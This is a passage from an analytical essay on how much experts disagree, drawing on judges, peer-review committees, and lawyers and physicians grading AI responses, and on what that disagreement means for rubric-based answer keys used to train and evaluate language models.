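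### Asylum and the luck of the draw

Large differences between averages can still be very informative. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) examined decisions on real American asylum claims, including about 133,000 by 884 asylum officers and 140,000 by 225 immigration judges. No two officials at the same level decided the same claim. But each regional office assigned cases to its officers at random, so officers who handled many applicants from one country should have seen similar mixtures of strong and weak claims.

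In one regional office, the share of Chinese applicants granted asylum ranged from 0% to 68%, depending on the officer. In the Miami immigration court, one judge granted 5% of claims from Colombians and another granted 88%. At those rates, the two judges would have disagreed on at least 83 of every 100 claims if they had heard the same ones.

A gap that large is hard to explain as a difference between two defensible schools of thought. An applicant has to show a well-founded fear of persecution, and the official has to decide whether the applicant is telling the truth. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues point out that experienced officials should differ relatively little on the law, though assessments of honesty are more subjective. Two officials may reasonably differ in how much doubt they tolerate before sending someone back to possible danger. But whether the person was imprisoned or threatened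 is a question of fact, and at least one of the Miami judges was probably getting many of those facts wrong.

The researchers also found that grant rates varied with the judge's sex and previous work, and with whether the applicant had a lawyer. A lawyer may improve the evidence in a case, but the judge's career doesn't change what happened to the applicant. An answer key built from past asylum decisions would carry both influences into training, and its labels would not distinguish between them.

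### Naming the jurisdiction

Courts can also disagree openly about what the law is. In the United States, a federal appeals court's interpretation of a statute binds the trial courts in its region, or circuit. Other circuits may interpret the same words differently until the Supreme Court settles the matter.

From 2012 to 2021, two federal appeals courts disagreed about whether an employee who was allowed to use a database violated the federal computer-fraud statute merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. The court that covers California held that the employee did not, and the court that covers Florida and Georgia held that the employee did. The judges interpreted the same statute and gave full reasons, so this is a clear case of legitimate disagreement. A lawyer in San Francisco and a lawyer in Atlanta would both have been right to give opposite advice.

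A question writer can deal with this split by naming the circuit and the date. The date matters because the Supreme Court chose the narrower reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which made any key that followed the Atlanta court wrong. Similarly, naming the state deals with differences in state rules on schools of medical thought. Naming the circuit doesn't help if that circuit has not yet ruled. A good answer then has to explain both readings and predict which one the court would prefer, and capable lawyers may predict differently.

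Naming the jurisdiction reduces disagreement even less when the law leaves the decision to the judge's discretion. Partridge and Eldridge's judges in the Southern District of New York applied the same statutes, yet their sentences in the extortion case ran from 5 to 20 years. Sentences depended much less on the district than on the individual judge, and long experience on the bench did not bring judges closer to agreement. A rubric for this case could safely require the model to state the maximum penalty, because every judge would accept that. But a criterion that rewarded recommending "about ten years" would favor one answer from the middle of a very wide range.

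Ramji-Nogales and colleagues found that one federal appeals court was about 12 times as likely as another to rule for asylum seekers from the same 15 countries. The gap could reflect conflicting precedents, but it could also reflect different habits or different mixtures of cases. A model could therefore use the name of the circuit to predict the outcome without learning which legal argument was correct.

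### Two committees, one paper

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, ran a cleaner test in 2014, when its organisers, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes how the 2021 organisers repeated the experiment on a larger scale. Each copy of a paper had its own reviewers and its own area chair, who ran the discussion and recommended a decision. In 2021 the committees did not know that a second copy existed.

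| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the comparison | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by only one committee | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| The same, if committees chose at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The disagreement rates give a kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of about 0.31 in 2014 and 0.34 in 2021. The 2021 figure slightly overstates agreement because it counts as agreement 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed 26.6% of the time and kappa was again about 0.31.

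The committees agreed least about which papers were best. In 2021 one committee chose 29 of the papers for prominent presentation and the other chose 25, but only 3 were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest that choosing such papers is more subjective than scoring them, since it also depends on factors like how much a paper would interest a broad audience. A developer who trains a model on only the most celebrated papers may therefore be using the least reproducible labels.

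Many of the split decisions were close calls. The disagreement rate fell to 16.0% when Beygelzimer and colleagues counted a pair of decisions as agreeing if one committee had marked its decision as easy to move up or down. They also showed area chairs and senior area chairs the other committee's reviews and asked what had happened. In 48% of the answers, the chairs considered the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. They stood by their own decision in 45% and thought the other committee had been right in only 7%.

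Some chairs said one committee had missed an incorrect proof or closely related earlier work. Others said expert reviewers had valued the contribution differently. For 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite verdicts. The survey doesn't reliably show how common each cause was, because chairs gave feedback on fewer than half of the split papers and both committees replied for only 18.

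Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, used the 2014 scores to estimate how much of each review was personal. Their model treats the score from reviewer *j* for paper *i* as a sum:

$$y_{i,j} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{i,j}$$

Here *f* is the part of the score that reviewers share, *b* is how generous the reviewer is in general, and *ε* is the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. Their estimated variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, so generosity accounted for about 9% of the variation. After the organisers corrected for it, half of the remaining variation was shared judgment and half was personal opinion.

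The personal share may be even larger than half. Each committee's score averages at least three reviewers, which should cancel much of the personal part. If the reviewers were independent, the model's variances would imply a correlation of about 0.75 between two committees' average scores, but Cortes and Lawrence observed 0.55. Discussion within a committee could have made its reviewers' scores more alike than their independent judgments were. In 2021, discussion did little to bring separate committees' scores closer together. The correlation between their averages was 0.575 in the initial reviews and 0.586 in the final ones.

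Beygelzimer and colleagues asked researchers who had written several papers together to rank those papers by scientific contribution. Co-authors disagreed about which of two papers was better about a third of the time. They have nearly all the relevant information about their own work, so they are probably applying different standards. This is some evidence that reviewers don't disagree only because they lack the time to understand a paper fully.

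Grant reviewers have even less to go on, since the research has not happened yet. Pier and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. They found no agreement beyond chance in the reviewers' ratings. The reviewers also differed in how they turned a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score, much as the judges disagreed about how severe three years in prison is. All 25 applications had eventually won funding, so the experiment mainly tested whether reviewers could rank good proposals. It does not show that they can't recognise a bad one.

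### Training a model to have taste

Developers have begun to train models to pick promising ideas, an ability researchers sometimes call "scientific taste". Experts agree even less about which ideas are promising than about finished papers. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had language researchers score short project proposals from people and from a model. Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers' scores to pick out the best and worst quarters of the ideas. The other half of the scores matched that division only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

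A developer could use conference acceptance as the answer key, rewarding a model for preferring a paper that NeurIPS accepted over one that it rejected. At the 2021 rates, a second pair of independent committees would make the same two decisions only about 42% of the time. They would give both papers the same verdict about half the time and reverse the order 7 or 8% of the time. The label is informative, since reversals are much rarer than confirmations, but for many pairs, other reviewers in the same field would not repeat the preference.

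In *CycleResearcher*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict the scores that reviewers give to machine learning papers, then used its predictions to reward a second model that writes papers. The first model's error in predicting a paper's score was about 27% lower than that of individual human reviewers. A model that learns to predict the average avoids each reviewer's personal deviation, so its lower error doesn't show that it judges papers better than they do. Cortes and Lawrence's figures suggest how large that deviation is. The second model learns to write papers that the average reviewer at one kind of conference would score highly.

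*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses citations instead. It trains a judge model on about 700,000 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, to pick the one with many more citations. The judge's choices then serve as the reward for a model that proposes ideas. No panel has to agree on this answer key, because it records what a whole research community chose to cite. It therefore reflects the majority's taste, including its preference for fashionable topics, and ideas that matter greatly to a small field tend to lose.

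The papers reviewers score highly may not be the ones cited most. Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence found practically no correlation (0.05) between the review scores of 414 accepted papers and their later citations. Among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores did tend to be cited more. They concluded that reviewers had been good at identifying weak papers but not strong ones. A model trained on review scores and one trained on citations would probably rate weak papers similarly but could rate strong papers very differently.

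Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, had a language model extract research goals and grading rubrics from published papers, then trained another model to write plans that satisfied them. Machine learning experts approved 84% of the rubrics and preferred the trained model's plan to the untrained model's for 70% of the goals. This is evidence that the training helped, but as in the *PRBench* review, the experts were judging finished criteria rather than writing their own. Because each rubric comes from a paper, it is likely to favour that paper's approach, and a good plan that takes a different approach may lose points.

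An answer key can sometimes rest on experimental results instead of taste. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested predictions of which of two ideas would perform better on a set of benchmarks. Human experts in language research were right 48.9% of the time, about chance, and the researchers' system was right 64.4% of the time. Because experiments determine the answer, an expert who disagrees with the key is mistaken, however good the reasons. But the question is narrow, since a benchmark result doesn't show whether an idea was worth pursuing.

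### Noise or a plurality of standards

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, treat this variation as a fault. They define noise as unwanted variability in judgments that ought to be the same, and they recommend that organisations measure it by giving the same cases to several of their own professionals. Their argument is strong for courts, since judges exercise the power of one state and a defendant should not receive ten extra years because the case was randomly assigned to a different judge. On this view the judges' reasons hardly matter, because the defendant's sentence still depends on chance even if each judge follows a careful philosophy.

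Others are more willing to accept the variation. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*, Stephen Legomsky, an immigration scholar who replied to *Refugee Roulette*, cautioned against drastic responses and concluded that people sometimes have to live with inconsistency. Cortes and Lawrence warn against removing the subjective element from peer review. They point out that two committees that accepted papers by number of references would agree perfectly, but both would be wrong.

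These views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different questions. Whether variation is unwanted depends on what an institution owes the people it deals with, while the legitimacy of a disagreement depends on the reasons behind each judgment. A long sentence meant to protect the public and a short one meant to rehabilitate the offender can both be defensible, but it can still be unfair for luck to determine which one the offender gets. Guidelines may be the right response, but adopting them doesn't show that judges who preferred other sentences made an error.

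A court has to impose a single sentence, but a model advising a defence lawyer can say that judges would probably give anything from 5 to 15 years, and explain why. An answer key that accepts only ten years would penalise that answer, though it is more accurate and useful than a single figure. The argument for uniformity is stronger where a model makes the decision itself, for example by screening grant applications, because the applicants have the same claim to equal treatment as defendants.

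Cortes and Lawrence ask whether, if some errors are inevitable, it is better for all reviewers to make the same ones. They think variation among reviewers can protect an unusual kind of paper from consistent rejection. They also found that more than a third of the papers NeurIPS rejected in 2014 later appeared in other high-quality venues, where different reviewers read them. A response that a rubric undervalues gets no such second reading, because the same rubric scores it every time the model produces it.

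## What rubric validation studies measure

Experts have to catch a rubric's faults before training begins. For most datasets, a second expert does this by reading the finished rubric and judging whether it is sound.

### How PRBench checks its rubrics

Akyürek and colleagues at the data company Scale AI put each PRBench rubric through several checks. A finance or legal professional writes a question and a rubric of 10 to 30 criteria, and weights each criterion between −10 and +10. A second professional from the same field edits the rubric and sends comments to its author. Software then checks that the criteria follow design rules, such as that each one tests only one thing. After data collection, an expert who did not write the task marks each criterion "agree" or "disagree" and gives a short reason.

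This last step produced the 93.9% approval rate. The instructions don't include checking whether a criterion's weight is right. The design rules also require a rubric to cover every aspect of a perfect response, but this step doesn't test whether it does.

Akyürek and colleagues describe the 93.9% as agreement between experts, but it is closer to an approval rate. Whoever wrote a criterion has already endorsed it, so one of the two votes is always yes. When one rater always gives the same verdict, the agreement expected by chance equals the observed agreement, so kappa is 0 whether the reviewer approves 94% of the criteria or 50%.

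Other datasets also rely on review. For *Xpertbench* (2026), a language model drafts each rubric from the question and an expert's reference answer. An expert then develops the draft into detailed criteria, so even the rubric's author starts by reacting to the model's list. At least one more expert reviews the criteria, and senior experts spot-check about 30% of the tasks.

### From single criteria to whole rubrics

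Training uses the whole rubric, and a high approval rate for single criteria can still leave most rubrics with something in dispute. The median legal rubric in PRBench has 17 criteria. If the 93.9% applies to each criterion and reviewers' objections fall independently, the chance that a rubric of that length contains no disputed criterion is

$$0.939^{17} \approx 0.34$$

About two-thirds of such rubrics would therefore contain at least one disputed criterion. The chance is 47% for the shortest rubrics, which have 10 criteria, and 85% for the longest, which have 30.

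Disputes are unlikely to be independent, however. A lawyer who thinks that a claim belongs in arbitration might reject the criterion about which court to use, and then the ones about filing deadlines and motions in that court. If objections cluster like this, they affect fewer rubrics. The table shows how much the answer changes for rubrics with 17 criteria when the overall approval rate stays at 93.9%:

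| How disputes fall | Rubrics with at least one disputed criterion |
|---|---|
| Independently | 66% |
| Always two in the same rubric | 52% |
| Always five in the same rubric | 21% |
| On every criterion of a rubric or on none | 6% |

If disputed criteria were clustered in the same rubrics, more rubrics would have none, but the affected ones would be much worse. A single disputed criterion worth one point hardly changes a reward, but five in the same rubric could decide which response scores higher.

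Some of these objections probably concern slips or poor wording rather than legitimate disagreement. The reviewers' written reasons could separate these cases, but the published figure combines them.

Reviewers rejected 6.1% of PRBench's criteria, but this figure could also miss disputes. If a criterion divides the profession evenly, a single reviewer chosen at random has a 50% chance of approving it. If every objection came from criteria like this, they would make up about 12% of all criteria, twice the share that reviewers rejected, and the median legal rubric would contain two of them. A reviewer who trained in the same place as the criterion's author would probably notice even fewer disputes.

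### Agreement about grades

The other PRBench figure, a kappa of 0.589, comes from pairs of experts who graded responses by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. If they judged about half the criteria to be met, that kappa would mean they gave the same mark 79% of the time. On a rubric with 17 criteria, they would differ on three or four.

Experts can approve nearly every criterion in a rubric and still often disagree about whether a response meets it. Two lawyers may both think that a response should explain the filing deadline, but one may accept a vague sentence that the other considers inadequate. Wording the criterion more clearly can reduce this disagreement. Akyürek and colleagues also found that two of the three language models they tested agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other (kappas of 0.603 and 0.605), which supports using a model to apply the rubric.

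Some developers accept a rubric only if evaluators agree on the grades. In *FinProBench*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) require a kappa of at least 0.75 between two evaluators, who may be human experts or language models, and revise or remove criteria with low agreement. This makes the reward more consistent, but the remaining criteria can't show how often experts would have disagreed about the original set. One-sided criteria can also pass, because they are often easy to grade.

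In *CounselBench*, a study of answers to mental health questions, experts agreed more closely. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) recruited 100 mental health professionals and had five of them rate each answer. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for several raters and penalizes small differences between ratings less than large ones. Alpha ranged from 0.72 for toxicity to 0.83 for empathy, and was 0.82 for overall quality.

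These figures are high for such a subjective field, but two things made agreement easier. The raters all used the same form, so none of them had to decide which qualities matter in a counselling answer. The answers also differed greatly in quality. On a five-point scale, the average overall score was 4.29 for one model and 2.60 for human therapists who had answered online.

The alpha figures also leave out a yes-or-no question about whether a response gave advice that only a licensed professional should give. Professionals' answers to this question differed significantly with their level of experience. The answer depends on where a counsellor draws the boundary of proper practice, and schools of thought seem likely to differ on that.

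For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of work from many occupations, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues had professionals compare finished pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced them. The experts agreed with one another about 71% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. As in *CounselBench*, the experts judged the work itself, so neither study's agreement figure measures whether they would have written similar rubrics for it.

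### Approving a criterion and thinking of it

When a dismissed employee asks what to do next, a lawyer writing the rubric has to think of the deadline for bringing a claim, decide to include it and choose its weight. A reviewer who reads the criterion "states the three-month deadline" only has to confirm that the deadline is correct and relevant.

Two experts can approve every criterion in each other's rubrics and still write rubrics that differ substantially. For example, a legal question might have 40 accurate and relevant criteria, including 8 so central that every competent lawyer would use them. If two lawyers each write a rubric with those 8 criteria and 9 picked at random from the other 32, each would approve all 17 of the other's criteria, but the two rubrics would share only 10 or 11 on average. A response could therefore score well under one rubric and poorly under the other.

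Approval studies are better at finding direct conflicts, provided that the reviewer belongs to the other school.

### Three analysts, two rubrics

Comparing two complete rubrics brings some of these differences into view. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *FinAutoRubric*, built a system in which language models research and write finance rubrics under general guidance from experts. Three in-house analysts then compared its rubrics with expert-written ones for 45 questions from three public benchmarks. They did not know which rubric was which, and chose the one they would rather grade with:

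| Analyst | Preferred the generated rubric | Tie | Preferred the expert's rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 39 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 34 | 1 | 10 |
| C | 34 | 5 | 6 |

Each analyst clearly preferred the generated rubrics overall, but they made exceptions on different questions, and all three gave the same verdict on only 23 of the 45. Pairs of analysts agreed 66.7% of the time. Because 79% of all verdicts favoured the generated rubric, chance alone would produce 65.5% agreement, so kappa is just 0.03. Gwet's AC1, which assumes less chance agreement when one verdict dominates, is 0.60 for the same votes.

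All six of analyst C's exceptions, where C voted for the expert rubric, came from a benchmark whose expert rubrics gave credit for every step of a calculation. All five of analyst A's came from another benchmark, where the expert rubrics mostly rewarded the final outputs and the generated ones added points for inputs and intermediate steps. Analyst B often objected to flat lists of steps because a useless answer that stopped halfway could still earn half the points. Analyst C argued that credit for each step shows where a mistake happened and keeps one error from removing credit for the rest of the answer.

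Whether a rubric should give credit for each step or mostly for the outcome looks like a legitimate disagreement, because both policies are reasonable and no missing fact would settle it. The choice would also affect training, since a model earns reward for partial progress under step-by-step rubrics but earns little under outcome-heavy ones until it reaches a usable answer. Reviewers who judge criteria one at a time might never notice this difference.

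The review also showed that an expert can prefer a rubric without noticing its errors. Three of the 45 expert rubrics contained a factual mistake. Analysts A and C, who used an assistant with web access to check figures, identified all three. Analyst B did not use the assistant and identified none. For a question about the restaurant chain Shake Shack, B judged the rubrics by their weighting and chose the expert's, even though that rubric included costs that the profit measure excludes.

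Lee and colleagues also measured how much the two kinds of rubric overlap. For each expert criterion, a panel of three language models checked whether the generated rubric contained one with the same requirement. On one benchmark, FrontierFinance, the generated rubrics covered only 44.6% of the expert criteria, even when the panel ignored differences in the expected values. Yet the analysts preferred the generated rubric in 42 of their 45 judgments on that benchmark. The analysts often complained that the expert's rubric rewarded facts the question didn't ask for.

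These analysts were happy to grade with rubrics that left out more than half of what another expert had written. This shows that experts can strongly approve of a rubric that overlaps little with another expert's. The result can't show how much two human experts' rubrics would overlap, because there were only three analysts and one of the two authors was a machine.

### Two clinicians write for the same case

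The closest thing to a test with two human authors is *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), which studied a system that turns spoken medical consultations into notes. For each of 823 cases, two clinicians each independently compared several versions of the note, picked the best and the worst, and wrote a rubric. The researchers accepted a rubric only if a scoring model using it, over three runs, always rated its author's best pick above the worst.

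Every accepted rubric therefore reproduced part of its author's judgment. The researchers used each of the two clinicians' rubrics to rank ten new notes for each case, then compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. In the later experiments, tau between the two clinicians' rubrics was only 0.38 to 0.43. If there were no tied scores, a tau of 0.40 would mean that the rubrics put 70% of pairs of notes in the same order.

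When the model scored the same note twice with the same clinician's rubric, the median difference was zero, so inconsistent scoring doesn't explain this result. Part of the explanation may be that nearly all the later notes were good. Their median score was about 95% and at least a quarter scored 100%, so the rankings depended on small differences and had many ties. Tau might be higher for notes that differed more in quality.

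Several features of the study probably made the rubrics more alike, though. Clinicians could start from a draft prepared for the case. Every rubric had to include one criterion on completeness and another on avoiding repetition, and the median rubric had only five criteria. The subject may also have contributed, since clinicians can agree on whether a note records a treatment plan correctly without agreeing on the plan. The same team's companion paper, *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), reports that clinicians consistently found it hard to write criteria for treatment planning. One complained that the rubrics became "very generic", mostly for treatment plans.

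Experiments in which language models write the rubrics support the same conclusion. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026), the average correlation between model evaluators' scores was about 0.24 when each evaluator wrote its own rubric and about 0.62 when the evaluators used a standard rubric structure. The paper interprets the lower correlation as evidence of different but valid standards, but poor rubrics could also explain some of it.

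*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) compares rubrics written by a single model, which produced three separate rubrics for each programming task. The three sets looked similar, each averaging about ten criteria per rubric. But the score for the same piece of code varied about four times as much between rubrics as it did when judges repeatedly applied one rubric. A human author might be inconsistent too, so a difference between two experts' rubrics would not prove that the experts belong to different schools of thought.

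### The missing test

Nobody seems to have published a direct measurement of how much the criteria overlap when two experts write rubrics for the same professional task. Shah and colleagues had suitable pairs of rubrics, but they compared only the rankings in their published work.

A good version would give both experts the same question, with no draft and no required criteria. Matching the resulting criteria by wording would be difficult, because "warns about the deadline" and "tells the client to file by Friday" overlap without being identical. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) instead edits a response so that it passes or fails one criterion in one rubric, then checks whether the score under the other rubric changes. When researchers compared generated and expert rubrics this way, 82–87% of the generated criteria that a response had initially failed were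 irrelevant to the expert's rubric.

Each expert should then review the other's criteria. If an expert approves a criterion they had not written, the difference is an omission, and a longer rubric could include it. If they reject it, the two experts may hold conflicting standards. The protocol in *CLR-voyance* (2026), a project on decisions about hospital patients, partly does this by letting clinicians judge a rubric's existing criteria and add new ones. But clinicians who have already read the rubric may overlook the same things its author did. Asking some experts to write a second rubric for the same task weeks later would show how much of the difference between experts comes from their own inconsistency.

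The test need not be expensive. Shah and colleagues estimate that a clinician's rubric took about 18 minutes and cost $29.50. PRBench's legal rubrics are more than three times as long, so if cost rises in proportion to length, a second rubric for each of 100 legal tasks would cost about $10,000 in total.

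## Noise, missing context or schools of thought

Two studies of doctors who graded AI models' answers to health questions reached nearly opposite conclusions about why the doctors disagreed. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that missing information makes physicians disagree more but genuine medical uncertainty does not. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) concluded that psychiatrists disagree because they hold different and equally defensible views of good care.

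The difference matters to developers because fuller prompts can fix only the first kind of disagreement.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein divide noise into three components. Suppose several doctors mark whether chatbot replies give clear advice about seeking urgent care. Level noise is a difference in strictness, as when one doctor passes 85% of the replies and another passes 65%. Pattern noise occurs when doctors pass different replies, even if they pass the same share overall, perhaps because one dislikes vague wording and the other dislikes needless alarm. Occasion noise occurs when a single doctor passes a reply in the morning and fails it in the afternoon.

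Schools of thought produce pattern noise because they lead their members to particular answers on particular cases. Quirks that no colleague shares also produce it, so a large amount of pattern noise doesn't prove that schools exist.

### Sixty thousand yes-or-no marks

Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 marks from HealthBench, each recording whether one of 186 physicians thought an AI response met a given criterion. The marks cover 29,511 pairs of a response and a criterion. Physicians marked the criterion as met 77.0% of the time and disagreed with each other on 22.5% of the pairs.

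Agreement on 77.5% of cases sounds high, but two physicians who each said "met" 77% of the time at random would disagree on only 35.4%. The approximate kappa is therefore

$$\kappa \approx 1 - \frac{0.225}{2 \times 0.77 \times 0.23} \approx 0.36$$

The true value is probably slightly higher, around 0.37, because a few cases had three to five graders and count as split if even one dissented.

To find where the variation in marks comes from, Borgohain and Mariathas fitted a statistical model with one term for the physician and another for the criterion. The physician accounted for 2.4% of the variation and the criterion for 15.8%. They describe the remaining 81.8% as pattern noise and occasion noise combined.

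That description overstates the noise. The model has no term for the individual case, so the 81.8% also includes real differences between good and bad responses. Kappa gives a rough idea of how large those differences are, because for yes-or-no marks it approximates the share of variation that two graders have in common. About 37% of the variation is common to both physicians, and the criterion explains 16 points of it. The other 21 points should come from responses that really did meet or fail the criterion:

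| Source of variation in marks | Approximate share |
|---|---|
| Some criteria are easier to meet than others | 16% |
| Some responses meet a given criterion and others don't | 21% |
| Some physicians are stricter overall | 2% |
| Pattern noise and occasion noise | 61% |

Physicians' tiny share of the variation measures only level noise, so it doesn't rule out schools of thought. A profession could have two schools of equal size that give opposite marks on 45% of cases, with each school the stricter one in half of those cases. Two physicians picked at random would come from different schools half of the time, so they would disagree on 22.5% of all cases, the same rate as in HealthBench. Yet all the physicians would pass the same share of cases, so differences between physicians would account for none of the variation.

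In a profession with no schools, where every physician tossed a coin on those same 45% of cases, pairs would again split on 22.5% of all cases, and the physicians' share would again be close to zero. The published shares can't distinguish these two professions. In the data, 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders, so most splits were one against one, and no physician graded the same case twice.

One result does suggest that physicians have stable preferences. Borgohain and Mariathas tried adding a term for how strict each physician is about each criterion. It accounted for about half of the variation previously attributed to the criterion, which would be roughly 8% of all variation, three times as much as general strictness. A physician who repeatedly fails responses that colleagues would pass on the same criterion is applying a personal standard, or at least a consistent reading of the wording.

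The data also leave out the disputes most likely to divide schools of thought. All the marks concern 34 "consensus criteria", which HealthBench's developers selected because physicians agreed they mattered. A rubric item awarding seven points for an immediate antibiotic would have been unlikely to be selected.

### How much missing context explains

The evidence about missing context comes from labels that physicians had attached to some of the HealthBench prompts. A prompt has reducible uncertainty if it leaves out facts or uses ambiguous wording, and irreducible uncertainty if medicine itself has no clear answer. Borgohain and Mariathas compared how often graders split on each kind:

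| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Split between physicians |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Any reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% |

The odds of a split were 2.55 times as high when there was reducible uncertainty. A separate set of labels showed the same pattern, with splits on 35.3% of cases where the prompt gave too little context and 25.8% of cases where it gave enough.

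Borgohain and Mariathas stress that the uncertainty labels explain only about 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. This makes the effect sound smaller than it may be. If supplying the missing facts reduced the disagreement rate from 28.0% to 13.2%, about 31% of all the splits in the table would disappear. Fuller prompts would then be well worth writing, though most of the disagreement would remain.

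That estimate assumes that missing facts cause all of the extra disagreement. The odds ratio of 2.55 comes from the raw percentages and does not adjust for which criteria the physicians were applying. When a prompt lacks facts, physicians can also reasonably differ about whether a model should answer at once or ask for more information first. Among the seven groups of criteria in the data, the group about seeking context had the highest rate of disagreement, at 30.0%. Some of the effect of missing context may therefore come from physicians' different standards.

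The finding that medical uncertainty has no effect is also weaker than it sounds. Its confidence interval is compatible with a disagreement rate from about 11% to 16%, which rules out a large effect but not a modest one. More importantly, the physicians were grading responses, not choosing treatments. Two doctors who would treat a patient differently can easily agree that a response states that the evidence is unclear. Their consistency in grading such a response therefore doesn't show that they would write the same answer key.

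### Three psychiatrists and eight scales

Jafari and colleagues studied a task that leaves experts more freedom. They wrote messages from imaginary users with conditions ranging from ADHD to psychosis, and collected 360 responses from four language models. Three certified psychiatrists discussed the scoring scales in a 90-minute calibration session. Each then rated every response from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight scales, without knowing which model had written it.

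| Scale | ICC | Rater A's average | Rater B's average | Rater C's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
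| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Researchers often call an ICC below 0.40 poor, and no scale reached 0.30.

Part of the disagreement is probably due to the responses being similar in quality. All four models were fairly capable, and most of the averages fall between 3.5 and 4.8. When responses hardly differ in quality, even small differences between raters make up most of the variation in scores. The professionals in *CounselBench* agreed much more closely, but they were rating answers that ranged from poor to very good.

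### Which way the harm scales run

Jafari and colleagues state in their analysis that higher scores on the two harm scales mean more harm. They therefore take rater C's high scores as a sign that C considered the responses especially dangerous, which would fit C's low scores for empathy and boundaries.

The severity scale in the rubric shown to the psychiatrists runs in the opposite direction, from 1 (death or irreversible harm is likely) to 5 (no foreseeable harm). The averages also make sense only in this direction, because otherwise all three psychiatrists would have rated ordinary replies from mainstream models as close to the most harmful possible.

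Rater C therefore saw less danger in the responses than the other two psychiatrists did, but gave the lowest scores for empathy and boundaries. This mix of strict and lenient scores strengthens the case that the psychiatrists differed in more than overall leniency.

### One psychiatrist's rule about disclaimers

The boundaries scale measures how clearly a response explains the model's limits and recommends professional help. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 responses a score of 2. C said in a later interview that a response earned a high score only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

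Both positions are reasonable, and C's was clearly deliberate. Most of the resulting disagreement is still level noise, meaning differences between the raters' averages. A rough calculation from the published averages and score counts suggests that these differences account for 60–70% of the variation on this scale. Removing them would raise the ICC from 0.087 to between 0.2 and 0.3, in line with the other scales.

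Jafari and colleagues draw stronger conclusions from two other figures. They report that when A gave a 4, C gave a 2 in 96% of cases, but C gave nearly everything a 2, so about 92% would be expected by chance. They also calculate a negative Krippendorff's alpha (−0.203) for this scale and conclude that when one psychiatrist scored a response high, the others systematically scored it low. Alpha can also fall below zero simply because raters' averages differ, and the positive ICC shows that the psychiatrists ranked the responses slightly similarly.

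Scoring every response equally strictly does little harm in training, because GRPO compares responses to the same prompt with one another. If C gave all 16 responses a 2, the scores would not change the policy. But if one of the 16 reminded the user that it came from an AI, C would probably score it well above the rest, and training would make the policy more likely to include that reminder. With A's scores, the reminder might make no difference.

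The wording of the scale also contributed. A score of 2 means "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", and a 4 requires a clear statement of the model's role and a recommendation to seek care when warranted. A response that recommends care and never oversteps, but doesn't mention being an AI, fits neither description. C seems to have focused on the missing disclaimer, and A on the recommendation to seek care.

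Two yes-or-no criteria, one for the reminder and one for the referral, would probably have led A and C to the same marks. They would still have disagreed about how many points the reminder was worth, which better wording can't settle.

### Three outlooks with one member each

Jafari and colleagues identified three clinical outlooks from the interviews. Rater A put safety first and asked whether a response could hurt someone. Rater B cared most about whether a response would lead the person to seek help, and considered a safe but cold reply a failure if it made the person close the chat. Rater C emphasised that advice suited to one culture may be wrong for another. Rater B said "There's no blood test for a good response" and denied that measurement could settle these differences.

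The interviews are good evidence that the psychiatrists had reasons for their scores, but weaker evidence that those reasons produced the scores, because the psychiatrists gave their reasons after they had finished rating. The federal judges similarly named their goals after choosing their sentences.

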